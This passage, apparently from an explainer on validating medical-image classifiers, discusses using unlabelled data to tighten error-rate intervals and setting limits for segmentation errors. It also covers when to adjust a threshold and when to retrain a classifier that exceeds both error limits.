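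Scores on the unlabelled images may narrow the intervals further. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines labelled and unlabelled cases to estimate true and false positive rates when the mix of cases has shifted. Its tests used simulated data and wine measurements, so the method has not yet been shown to help with medical images.

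For a segmentation model, experts draw masks for a sample of patients, including some without the target. The limits apply to both over-segmentation and under-segmentation.

If only one error exceeds its limit, the hospital can move the threshold and repeat the test on fresh cases, since a threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it. If both errors exceed their limits, no threshold will bring both within them, and the classifier needs retraining or replacement.
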